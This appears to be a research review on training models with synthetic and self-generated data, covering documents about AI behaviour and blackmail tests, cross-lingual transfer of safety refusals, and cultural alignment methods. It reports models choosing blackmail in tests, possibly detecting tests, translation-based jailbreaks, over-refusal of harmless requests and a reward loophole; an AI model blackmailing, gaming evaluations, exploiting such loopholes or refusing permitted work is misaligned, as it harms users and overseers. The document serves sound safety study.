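Surprisingly, bad examples sometimes helped, as they had in earlier work by Tice and colleagues. After post-training, their model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs made bad choices less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about any kind of misbehaviour may make it easier for a model to learn during RL what to avoid. The documents may also make models better at detecting tests, which would cast doubt on the positive honeypot results too.

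### A mixed result at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind got results somewhere in between. Its paper *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on forum threads, emails and research papers about a Gemini with good traits, then on chats that demonstrate those traits. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both the documents and the chats, so the data came from a teacher model in the same family.

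The chats improved behaviour on all four safety tests, which included tool use and a role-play with a deluded therapy client. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the improvement from the chats. These results followed many weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities. Early versions of the model could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, so a model can evidently learn the content before its behaviour changes.

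Some of the trouble came from how the documents were written. In many early ones, a character criticised Gemini and then suddenly realised that Gemini had been right. The researchers think this taught a muddled lesson, and they later told the writing model to avoid this plot. They also found that explaining how to trade traits off against each other, and when not to show them, seemed to work better than a short list of virtues.

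### What could explain the disagreement

The studies differ in almost everything at once.

| Study | Documents | Author | Model in training | Later training | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | The constitution, stories | Claude | Claude base models | Ordinary chats | Blackmail 65% → 19% |
| Li and colleagues | A spec and its reasons | Not named in their summary | Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B | Chats that follow the spec | Email test 48% → 5% and 14% → 7%, compared with chats alone |
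| Tice and colleagues | AIs choosing well in risky situations | Six outside models | New 6.9B model | SFT and DPO, some safety data | Matched questions 34% → 9% |
| OpenAI | The same collection | The same outside models | About the size of o4-mini | Reasoning SFT and RL, no safety data | Small on questions, mostly none elsewhere |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's good traits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Chats that show the traits | Better on most of four tests |

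The later training is the most likely explanation. Li and colleagues found that documents worked far better when followed by chats demonstrating the same values, and OpenAI's models had no such chats. Reasoning RL may also have weakened whatever the documents taught. When Baines and colleagues taught a Gemma model the shipping task with SFT, the charter documents made it 34 points more likely to follow the charter. With RL on the same tasks and no written-out reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the RL version did reason, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheaper crew. However, Anthropic's stories are evidence against this explanation. They helped when only ordinary chats followed, so chats demonstrating the same values can't always be necessary.

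The content of the documents could also matter. OpenAI's documents described assorted fictional AIs, such as a code monitor called Astra, while most of Anthropic's and Google's described the model being trained, by name. OpenAI's documents therefore had no single character whose values connected one case to the next. They did explain why the AI had rejected the worse option, so the difference can't simply be a lack of reasons. Anthropic's first stories complicate this explanation too, because they were about superintelligent AIs in general.

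Timing is harder to judge. OpenAI suggests that documents might have a more lasting effect earlier in training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this. A Qwen model wrote short first-person reflections on values, which the researchers inserted into ordinary web documents. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on the same reflections, either throughout pretraining or only near the end. On moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted, the version trained on reflections throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often. Late reflections didn't help on this test, although they did make the model more resistant to jailbreaks. Even the early reflections reduced risky choices only when the later chats expressed the same persona.

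Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of the benefit from documents in the last 1% of training. After post-training, the model trained on the documents only in that last stage chose badly in 15.2% of cases, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout. Perhaps late documents are enough for tests that resemble them, but earlier documents are necessary for less similar tests. Anthropic's results don't fit this explanation neatly, since its documents came late and still reduced blackmail.

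The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference in results. OpenAI used about as many tokens as Anthropic's largest collection contained, and far more than the 41 million used in the Qwen experiments, though OpenAI's model may have needed more.

The studies may disagree partly because they used different tests. In OpenAI's experiment, good examples also helped on blackmail, the one test that closely matches Anthropic's. OpenAI's negative result comes mainly from tests that the other studies didn't run. Anthropic found gains on its broader alignment assessment, but those don't show that there would be gains on OpenAI's tests. According to Baines and colleagues, *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026) also found benefits in several settings, though the effects were weaker when models had to resist active pressure.

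None of these studies shows whether it matters if the model being trained, or a closely related one, wrote the documents. Anthropic got a positive result with documents written by Claude, while OpenAI got a negative result with documents written by outside authors. But Tice and colleagues also used documents written by outside authors, and they found large gains.

To separate these explanations, a developer could make four copies of one pretrained model. They would train one copy on the scenarios with good choices, one on the scenarios with bad choices, and one on an equal amount of text about a constitution, and give the fourth no extra documents. From each copy, they would then do two separate reasoning RL runs, one with the same set of safety conversations and one without. They would test all eight models on Tice and colleagues' questions, the blackmail test, and OpenAI's chat and agent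 tests.

If the good scenarios helped across the tests only when safety conversations followed, the missing safety training would explain OpenAI's result. If only the constitution documents helped, even without the conversations, the documents' content would be the better explanation. If nothing helped on tests other than the questions and blackmail, the earlier successes would be largely due to the choice of tests. Training another copy on constitution documents that an outside model wrote from the same outlines would show whether the author matters. OpenAI has in effect already trained three of the eight models, but the variation between runs in the cheese experiment suggests that one run of each wouldn't be enough.

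## Transfer of safety training to other languages

A model that learned in English not to help people spy on their partners may get the same request in Swahili. Developers mostly rely on the refusal transferring to other languages, because safety data in those languages is scarce. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English.

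Early results showed that safety training transferred poorly to low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a 2023 test of GPT-4 by Yong and colleagues. Translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past the model's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

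### The hope that reasoning would solve the problem

Deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching a model written safety rules and training it to reason about them, might help safety training transfer across languages. A model that knows a rule could apply it to a request in any language it understands, much as o1 did with an encoded request. In its December 2024 announcement, OpenAI reported "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios" but gave no results by language, so the announcement doesn't establish that English safety data is enough.

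Later work gives some reason to doubt that safety training transfers across languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, a post from the AI safety education organisation BlueDot, points out that reasoning models learn to reason in the language of the prompt. If all the safety examples contain English reasoning, the model hasn't practised reasoning about safety in Swahili, which a Swahili request would require. The post recommends translating the reasoning as well as the prompts, but presents its explanation as an interpretation, not a proof.

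Training on a reasoning model's refusals can make a model easier to jailbreak. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes training several models on a teacher's refusals in multiple languages. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreak success rates rose for every student model, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing the teacher's ambiguous refusals reduced or reversed the increase. In languages left out of training, the outcome depended on the base model.

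### Refusals in twelve European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested English-only training more directly with RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 in which other developers had disabled refusals by removing a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They then used DPO to restore the refusals.

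Language models wrote the requests. Llama-3.1-70B, told to refuse, wrote the preferred answers, and a version of the same model with refusals disabled wrote the rejected ones. The data was therefore partly self-generated for the 70-billion-parameter model and teacher-generated for the 8-billion-parameter one. Two safety classifiers filtered the data.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The first group of languages is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The second is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which have fewer resources.

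| Training data | 8B, first group | 8B, second group | 70B, first group | 70B, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, refusals disabled | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Original Llama, refusals intact | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety training in English alone isn't enough. The larger model's results support this, since after English-only training it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. But the smaller model gave slightly fewer harmful answers after training in English alone (2.5% on average) than in all 12 languages (3.5%), although the paper's text says the full set worked best for both models. The English set also had a twelfth as many examples, so part of the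 larger model's gain from the full set may come from the extra data.

A more serious problem is that every preferred answer was a refusal. After English-only training, the small model was safer in Latvian than the original Llama (6.2% against 34.6%). It may have become better at recognising harm, or just more likely to refuse, like the Qwen model that López-Ávila and colleagues trained on political refusals. The main RefusEU tests don't include harmless requests that look dangerous, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

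English-only training also made the small model much more likely to reply in the wrong language. The share of replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English still prevents harm, but it doesn't help a user who can't read it. The safest outside model in the study, gpt-oss-20b, almost always replied with the same English sentence.

The researchers also trained the small model on one language at a time and found that transfer between two languages could be much weaker in one direction. After training in English, the model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of the Latvian requests. After training in Latvian, it gave them to 35% of the English requests. The paper suggests that refusals transfer better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, but some of its results don't fit this explanation. After training in French, the model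 gave harmful answers to 13.4% of the Italian requests but only 2.3% of the Polish ones, and training in English worked better for Polish than training in Czech did. The amount of English in the model's pretraining data may matter more than how closely two languages are related.

### West African languages

*LSR* (Linguistic Safety Robustness; Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 harmful requests in each of five languages. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

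These differences probably overstate the effect of language. The English requests were blunt, while the others had a cultural framing, such as a historical story or traditional medicine, so both language and framing changed. The scoring program identified refusals by English refusal phrases or very short replies, so it could count a longer refusal in Yoruba as compliance.

The sample was also small, at 14 requests, so a single answer moves the rate by seven points, and the gap between Yoruba and Igala is about three answers. The drop from English is large enough to take seriously, but the ranking of the four languages isn't reliable.

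### What happens inside the model

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the internal representations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had harmful English requests translated into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a second version of each with local wording and context.

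To find the English refusal direction $r_{\text{en}}$, the researchers subtracted a model's average internal activity on safe English prompts from its average on harmful ones. They calculated the same difference, $r_\ell$, for each other language $\ell$. The share of the English signal that the other language retains is

$$\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

If harmful requests shift the model's activity in exactly the same way in both languages, the share is 100%. If the two shifts have nothing in common, it is zero, and it is negative if they point in opposing directions. With the literal translations, the shares in percent were:

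| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than a tenth of the signal. The literal and localised versions produced almost the same shift (a similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means the same direction), so most of the signal was already missing after literal translation.

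Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models often understand a request but don't connect it to the mechanism for refusing. In one example consistent with this, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. Native speakers also found Llama's refusals comparatively better in Swahili, the one case with a stronger signal.

But the researchers acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. A low share could also mean that the model hardly understood the prompt. In Twi, models copied the question or inserted Bible verses, and in Amharic, some produced corrupted script. The models split Amharic words into many small tokens, which may distort the measurements regardless of how the models handle safety. A model could also recognise harm in Hausa through a different internal pattern, which this measure would miss.

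The behavioural check has similar limits. The models gave standard refusal phrases an average probability of only about 1%, but they could have refused in other words or in another language.

To test for a cause, researchers have to change the internal signal and see whether refusals follow. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which Liang and colleagues (2026) edited model weights so that harmful requests in low-resource languages produced internal activity like that of a safety-trained language. The edit made harmful answers less common and had little effect on reasoning. This result makes the missing connection a plausible cause, but doesn't show that the same problem explains the failures in these four African languages.

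Oppong and colleagues contrast their results with *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), which suggests that one refusal direction works across languages. The two findings may be compatible, because models of this size have had no explicit safety training in African languages. The languages covered by safety training could share a refusal direction that is missing in Twi.

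### Preference pairs from a model's own answers

Developers could cover more languages by having the model write its own training answers in each of them. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, did this for general quality with two models, EuroLLM-9B and the smaller aya-3B. The method has five steps:

1. Take 20,000 English prompts from an existing dataset and have a translation model translate them into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish.
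2. Have the model being trained write 64 answers to each prompt in each language.
3. Score the answers with an outside reward model, which learned from English preferences but is built on a multilingual model.
4. Use the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one. As the rejected one, use the answer whose score is closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean score for that prompt and $\sigma$ the standard deviation.
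5. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

The rejected answer is poor but usually not the worst of the 64, because earlier work in English found that this worked better. Zhang and colleagues argue that English preferences are enough because the reward model only needs to rank answers within a language, so its scores for Danish and Italian don't have to be comparable.

The table shows how training on all seven languages together changed the average score on EuroEval, a collection of tests that includes reading, knowledge and common sense.

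| Language | EuroLLM-9B | aya-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| English | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| French | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| German | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | +0.6 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | −0.5 |

These changes are small, and the gains depend on how the languages are combined. When EuroLLM was trained on each language separately, its score rose 3.6 points in Italian and fell 1.3 in Spanish. Across both ways of training, EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 cases and aya in seven. (The paper's text gives 11 for aya, but its table shows seven.) The method's clearer advantage is that it does little damage, whereas SFT on the dataset's translated answers lowered EuroLLM's scores by up to 9.9 points and aya's by up to 11.3.

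Answers to open-ended questions improved more. With one judge, the trained models beat the original models in all seven languages. Trained EuroLLM won 54% to 58% of comparisons, and trained aya won 56% to 66%. With a second judge, the margins were smaller, and trained aya won slightly less than 50% of comparisons in Danish and English.

EuroLLM also improved by 0.2 to 0.5 points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the training data. All three are closely related to languages that were in it, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer. In a separate experiment, training EuroLLM on Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh one at a time improved its open-ended answers in each language.

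Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM on answers from aya and concluded that the gains require training on a model's own text. The average gain over seven languages was about 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own answers and 0.2 with aya's. The difference is small, and because aya is a weaker model, it could come from the quality of the answers rather than from which model wrote them.

None of these tests measured safety. The same procedure might improve refusals if the reward model scored refusals higher than harmful answers in every language. But its English preferences would then also determine what counts as harmful in the other languages.

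### Using English answers as the standard

*LaCoMSA* (Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen, 2026) rewards an answer for resembling the model's own English answers, instead of using an outside reward model. The method relies on earlier evidence that a model's middle layers represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, even when the languages differ.

For a prompt in German, say, the model writes ten German answers and ten English answers to the English version. Let $h(y)$ be the model's middle-layer representation of an answer $y$. The first score for a German answer is its average similarity to the English ones:

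$$s(y)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\cos\left(h(y),h(y^{\text{en}}_i)\right)$$

This score has an obvious loophole. A model asked in German can get a high score by answering in English. The researchers therefore measure $\varphi(y)$, how much closer the answer is to typical German than to typical English in the final layer, and use the reward

$$R(y)=\sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\varphi(y)-s(y)\right]\right)s(y)$$

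where $\sigma$ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer in English has $s=0.9$ and $\varphi=-0.3$, and an answer in German has $s=0.8$ and $\varphi=0.3$. The first has the higher similarity, but its reward is 0.32, compared with 0.35 for the German answer.

The rewards determine which answers become preferred and rejected examples for DPO. The newly trained model then generates the data for a second round. In the main experiment, a model based on Llama 3 8B was trained on 3,000 prompts in five languages. The table shows the percentage of comparisons it won against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for answer length.

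| Language | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 2 without the language check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.2 | 26.0 | 22.8 | 26.0 |
| Spanish | 11.3 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 1.5 |
| Russian | 11.1 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| German | 10.2 | 16.8 | 17.9 | 1.9 |
| French | 11.6 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 1.4 |

Every language ended above its starting point, though English lost part of its gain in the second round. The last column shows how a small flaw in a reward can grow when a model trains on its own output. Without the language check, the model answered only 0.12% of the Russian prompts in Russian after two rounds.

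The tests covered chat quality, knowledge and reasoning, but not harmful requests or languages left out of training. In principle, the reward could spread refusals to other languages, because if the model refuses a request in English, a Swahili refusal would probably resemble its English answers more than compliance would. It would spread unnecessary refusals in the same way.

It would also pull answers towards whatever the model says in English. A German answer that correctly describes a local rule could score lower than one that repeats the English advice. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that similar internal representations may not capture culturally specific meanings.

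### Why translation misses local harms

Translated safety data keeps the people, substances and events in the English requests, so it can't cover a danger that the English data never mentioned. Lemofouet and colleagues give a Hausa example in which a model presented toxic local products as safe for people. A safety test translated from English would be unlikely to cover those products. A model may also refuse to praise an internationally known extremist group but not recognise the name of a local one.

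An insult can become harmless when translated literally, and an ordinary English word may be a slur elsewhere. The review also describes a study of harms that safety systems miss because their meaning shifts in translation.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tried to add local content without writing every request from scratch. Their pipeline takes a harmful English request and replaces the words that make it harmful with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance. The remaining template is safe enough for a model to translate without refusing. The model then fills the blanks in three ways:

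- with generic harmful terms, which gives a translated version
- with local groups, institutions or events from a "cultural card" about places where people speak the language
- with harmless terms, which gives an innocent request in nearly the same words.

Gemma-4-31B-IT wrote the templates, translations and cards, and other models checked them. The test set was built from 200 requests and covers 60 languages. A separate set, built from 2,500 other requests in 44 languages, provides the training data and a second test.

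Speakers of 11 of the languages reviewed a sample of the prompts and rated them as natural (4.43 out of 5) and culturally fitting (4.46). The reviewers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some of the apparent over-refusals in this study may be reasonable.

Because the versions share a template, they separate language from content better than the West African test does. The effect of translation depended heavily on the model. Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to none of the original English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B's rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation, and Qwen3.5-27B's was at or below 0.5% in both. A developer therefore can't use a model's English score to predict how it will behave in other languages, or even whether it will do worse.

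On the 60-language test, local content lowered the rate of harmful answers for five of seven leading models. When only these terms differed, requests with local terms and requests with generic terms drew harmful answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the failures occurred with both. A translated test can therefore give roughly the right failure rate but miss many of the requests that a model answers harmfully.

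### Training on templates in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues then trained several models on this kind of data. The first stage was SFT on refusals and helpful answers from a teacher model, Gemma, mixed with general instructions. In the second stage, each model wrote its own answers, and the researchers used pairs of them for DPO.

The table gives results for three chat models on the 60-language test. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, and the last three show the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

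| Model | Harmful answers before | After SFT | After DPO | Harmless refused before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |

The teacher's data produced most of the gain in safety, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Training the models on their own answers reversed much of this increase. Apertus ended up refusing fewer harmless requests than at the start, while Olmo still refused about seven times as many as at the start. The two stages differed in both training method and who wrote the answers, so the improvement may come from DPO rather than from using the models' own answers.

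The training also made the models worse at mathematics. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, and Apertus's fell from 63.3% to 51.4%. The researchers suspect that the general instruction data caused the drop, as it may have been of lower quality than the data the models had seen before.

At least 16 of the 60 test languages were not in the training data. Neuwinger and colleagues report that the models improved almost as much in these languages as in the training languages. This is encouraging for languages without safety data, and suggests that the models didn't just memorise refusals in each language.

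However, the same generator and the same kind of template produced both the training data and the test. On PolyTox, an outside test of toxic text in several languages, Olmo's rate improved from 7.0% to 5.7%, but Llama's worsened from 4.4% to 6.1% and Apertus's from 4.7% to 5.8%. The refusals carried over to new languages more reliably than to a different kind of test.

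## Teaching a model about cultures from its own answers

A refusal to help build a bomb is appropriate almost anywhere, but advice about weddings, religion or ageing parents that suits people in one place may not suit people in another, because their standards differ. Developers can't easily hire people from every country to write training answers, so some researchers have tried having the model generate them itself.

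The hypothesis is that a model has learned more about other cultures than its default answers show. If naming Kenya in the prompt brings out what the model has learned about the country, the model can generate its own training data about it.

### Evidence for hidden knowledge

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, and GPT-4o got this right when the question mentioned Japan.

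They then gave seven models two-option questions, such as which of two names is more likely locally. In one condition, the question was in English and began with a statement that the user lived in, say, Turkey. In the other, it was in Turkish and named no country. Models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher when the question named the country, and in one case 68 points higher.

The conditions also differ in language, so part of the gap may come from the models' weaker Turkish or Bengali. But adding one local word, such as a dish or a currency, to the local-language question greatly reduced the gap. The models evidently had much of the knowledge but needed a cue to use it.

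But naming a country in the prompt also made the models' short stories more alike, and a judge model rated them as more stereotyped. A model trained on such answers could learn the stereotypes along with the knowledge. When Veselovsky and colleagues added a direction to the model's internal activity instead of naming the country, the stories kept their variety and were less stereotyped. The training methods below all use prompts.

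### CultureSPA keeps the answers that change

Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, turned the hypothesis into a training method called CultureSPA. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct and 18 countries on five continents, with all the text in English. The method has four steps:

1. Take 260 questions from the World Values Survey, on 13 topics such as religion, migration and corruption. Show the model five examples at a time and have it write new multiple-choice questions, 1,000 per topic.
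2. Have the model answer each question as a person with its own values, then as a person from each of the 18 countries.
3. Keep a country's answer only if it differs from the answer given without a country.
4. Train the model on the remaining answers with SFT, naming the country in each prompt.

The model wrote all the answers and all the questions except the survey seeds. The researchers removed 153 of the 13,000 questions because they were duplicates or badly formatted. Step 3 then kept 62,127 answers out of about 231,000, so naming a country changed roughly 27% of them. Answers changed least for the United States and more for countries in Asia and Africa. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since a model that samples its answers can choose different answers to the same prompt.

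Unlike the hidden-instruction methods, CultureSPA leaves the country in the training prompt. This can make the model better at answering as a Kenyan when told to, but it doesn't teach the model to adapt when a Kenyan user never mentions Kenya.

Most of the improvement should come from the selection in step 3. The model already gives these answers to these prompts, and training a model on a representative sample of its own output doesn't change it on average.

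The researchers tested this by training the model on equal amounts of data selected in different ways. Training on answers that had changed worked best. Using answers that had stayed the same helped with a few countries, such as Canada and Britain, but made the model clearly worse for Asia and Africa. A random selection also helped, though less than the changed answers. This gain was larger than we would expect from the argument about faithful samples. Perhaps the sampling settings favoured the model's most likely answers, so the data exaggerated its preferences.

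Xu and colleagues conclude that answers that never change tend to reflect the model's biases, while answers that adapt to a country tend to represent it accurately. This may be true on average, but the filter checks only whether an answer changed, not whether it is right. Suppose naming Ethiopia changes 30 of 100 answers, correcting 18 and making 12 wrong. The filter keeps all 30, so 40% of the data is wrong. It also discards every question on which Ethiopians agree with the model's default, so the model may learn to exaggerate how much they differ from it.

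### How much the score rose

To measure the result, the researchers had the model answer the original 260 questions as a person from each country. Let $a_i^c$ be the most common answer to question $i$ among people in country $c$, and $r_i^c$ the model's answer, both as option numbers. The cultural alignment score is

$$S_c=\left(1-\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^c-r_i^c\right)^2}}{d_{\max}}\right)\times 100$$

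where $N$ is the number of questions and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance possible. Suppose there are two questions, one with options from 1 to 4 and one with options from 1 to 10, and the model misses by 1 on the first and by 3 on the second. The distance is $\sqrt{1+9}\approx 3.16$, the largest possible distance is $\sqrt{9+81}\approx 9.49$, and the score is 66.7.

A score in the high 60s therefore means that the model's answers are typically off by about a third of the scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because on questions with ten options, a model that always chose 5 would score at least 44 no matter how people answered.

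The table shows the average score over 18 countries. A "comparison" prompt also tells the model to think about how the country resembles three others and differs from three more. The last column is for a model trained on 77,086 answers written with comparison prompts.

| Prompt during the test | No training | CultureSPA | CultureSPA, comparison data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country named | 66.22 | 67.29 | 68.01 |
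| Country named, with comparison | 67.50 | 67.77 | 67.65 |
| Country named, plus five human answers | 67.33 | 68.45 | 68.26 |
| With comparison, plus five human answers | 67.66 | 69.11 | 68.96 |

With the simplest prompt, CultureSPA raised the average score from 66.22 to 67.29, or to 68.01 with the comparison data. But the untrained model scored 67.50 with the comparison prompt, so a developer could get most of the gain by writing a better prompt.

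The highest score, 69.11, also depended on human data. The prompt included five survey questions with the target country's most common answers, a technique from Choenni and Shutova's *Self-Alignment* (2025). Despite its name, the technique uses examples from people and involves no training.

The gains were uneven across countries. With the simplest prompt and ordinary CultureSPA, the score fell for Germany (69.91 to 69.08), China (65.51 to 65.10), Ethiopia (61.92 to 60.47) and New Zealand (71.39 to 71.25). Kenya and Nigeria gained more than two points each, as did the United States and Canada. The four African countries gained 1.0 point on average, no more than the other countries.

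The comparison data helped the African countries more, raising their scores by 2.8 points on average. Nigeria's score rose from 60.46 to 65.42. Germany was the only country whose score fell by more than a hundredth of a point. However, the researchers supplied the lists of countries to compare. Ethiopia's prompt, for instance, named Ukraine, China and Zimbabwe as similar. The method therefore used some outside information about how cultures relate.

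The amount of data also mattered. After training on a fifth of the examples, the model scored 65.52, below its starting score. With about four times the usual amount, it scored 67.53. General knowledge hardly changed, while the score on school-level mathematics fell from 79.3% to 77.9% in the standard version.

### The World Values Survey as a test

The 260 seed questions used to generate the training data are also the test questions. The model never trained on people's answers to them, but it did train on thousands of questions modelled on them. Memorising particular seed questions can't explain the result, because starting from only one question per topic gave almost the same score (67.28). But the topics, the multiple-choice format and the way of naming the country were the same in training and testing. The gain is therefore evidence of transfer to similar questions, not to conversations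 or advice, and Xu and colleagues list this as a main limitation. *C-Mining* (2026) reports that CultureSPA scored only 30.18% on CulturalBench-Hard, a test of cultural knowledge, below two methods that use outside data.

The survey has weaknesses as a test even when the training data is unrelated to it. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models the same questions in different ways and compared their average answers with those of real populations. The average squared difference was 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Mistral's difference from the United States was 0.022 when it reasoned first and sampled its answers, but 0.188 when it reasoned first and always took the most likely next token. Depending on how its answers are generated, the same model can look almost American or more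 foreign than any country in the comparison. CultureSPA's prompts asked for an option number with no reasoning, so its scores may depend on that choice.

A model can also match people's average answers without matching how those answers go together. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly answers to different questions go together, in people and in repeated runs of a model. In the setup where Mistral's averages were closest to Americans', the distance between its pattern and theirs was 1.62, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations.

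A model's alignment score can rise even as its answers become less varied. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), one of whom also led the work on CultureSPA, trained six models on people's survey answers from 14 countries, then had each model answer in the role of many different individuals. Every model's alignment improved, but a measure of how much answers differed between people from different countries fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 before training to below 11 afterward. For real people, the figure is 37.9.

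Nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time they were asked how much they trust people of another nationality. More than half of the people surveyed had chosen "trust somewhat". A cautious answer near the middle is never very far from what anyone said, so it gets a decent score even though it doesn't represent anyone well.

The training data in that experiment came from people, so self-generation didn't cause the problem. CultureSPA's score can miss a related problem, though, because it compares the model with a single answer per country and leaves out people who answered differently. There is some evidence that CultureSPA doesn't make the model's answers for different countries more alike. After training, the similarities between countries in the model's answers matched those in the survey more closely than before.

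### Trusting the more consistent language

CultureSPA uses only English, partly because Llama 3 matched Chinese opinions less well when asked in Chinese. Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, start from the opposite idea, that a model holds cultural knowledge in the local language and fails to retrieve it in English. Their method tries to find out which language has the better answer to each question and then teach it to the other. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

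1. The model turns facts about cultures into short paragraphs and writes questions about them. Google Translate provides each question in the local language.
2. The model answers each question several times in English and several times in the local language.
3. A program measures how similar the answers within each language are. The method trusts the language with the more consistent answers and picks the one most similar to the others.
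4. Google Translate puts that answer into the less consistent language.
5. The model criticises one of its own answers in that language by comparing it with the translated one.
6. Training uses a conversation made up of the question, the model's original answer, the critique and the translated answer.

For $N$ answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ in one language, the consistency score is the average similarity over all pairs:

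$$C=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\left(e(a_i),e(a_j)\right)$$

Here $e(a)$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of answer $a$, and the cosine is close to 1 when two answers mean nearly the same thing.

The model wrote the questions, answers and critiques, but the data also drew on outside sources, although the paper describes it as entirely self-generated. The seed facts came from two existing collections, CANDLE and CultureAtlas. Google supplied the translations, and a small Qwen model measured similarity. The 5,007 cultural examples were also mixed with 1,668 general ones from the Aya Dataset. Of these outside sources, the seed facts matter most, because they determine which customs the model is asked about.

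The researchers tested the model on BLEnD's questions about daily life. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Region | English before | English after | Local language before | Local language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 regions | 53.56 | 58.93 | 45.72 | 45.87 |
| Spain | 52.67 | 61.62 | 62.90 | 72.28 |
| China | 62.66 | 66.46 | 60.13 | 55.70 |
| Northern Nigeria (Hausa) | 35.38 | 38.90 | 24.62 | 21.32 |
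| Assam (Assamese) | 42.56 | 47.38 | 16.56 | 13.42 |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 40.68 | 44.70 | 4.24 | 1.69 |

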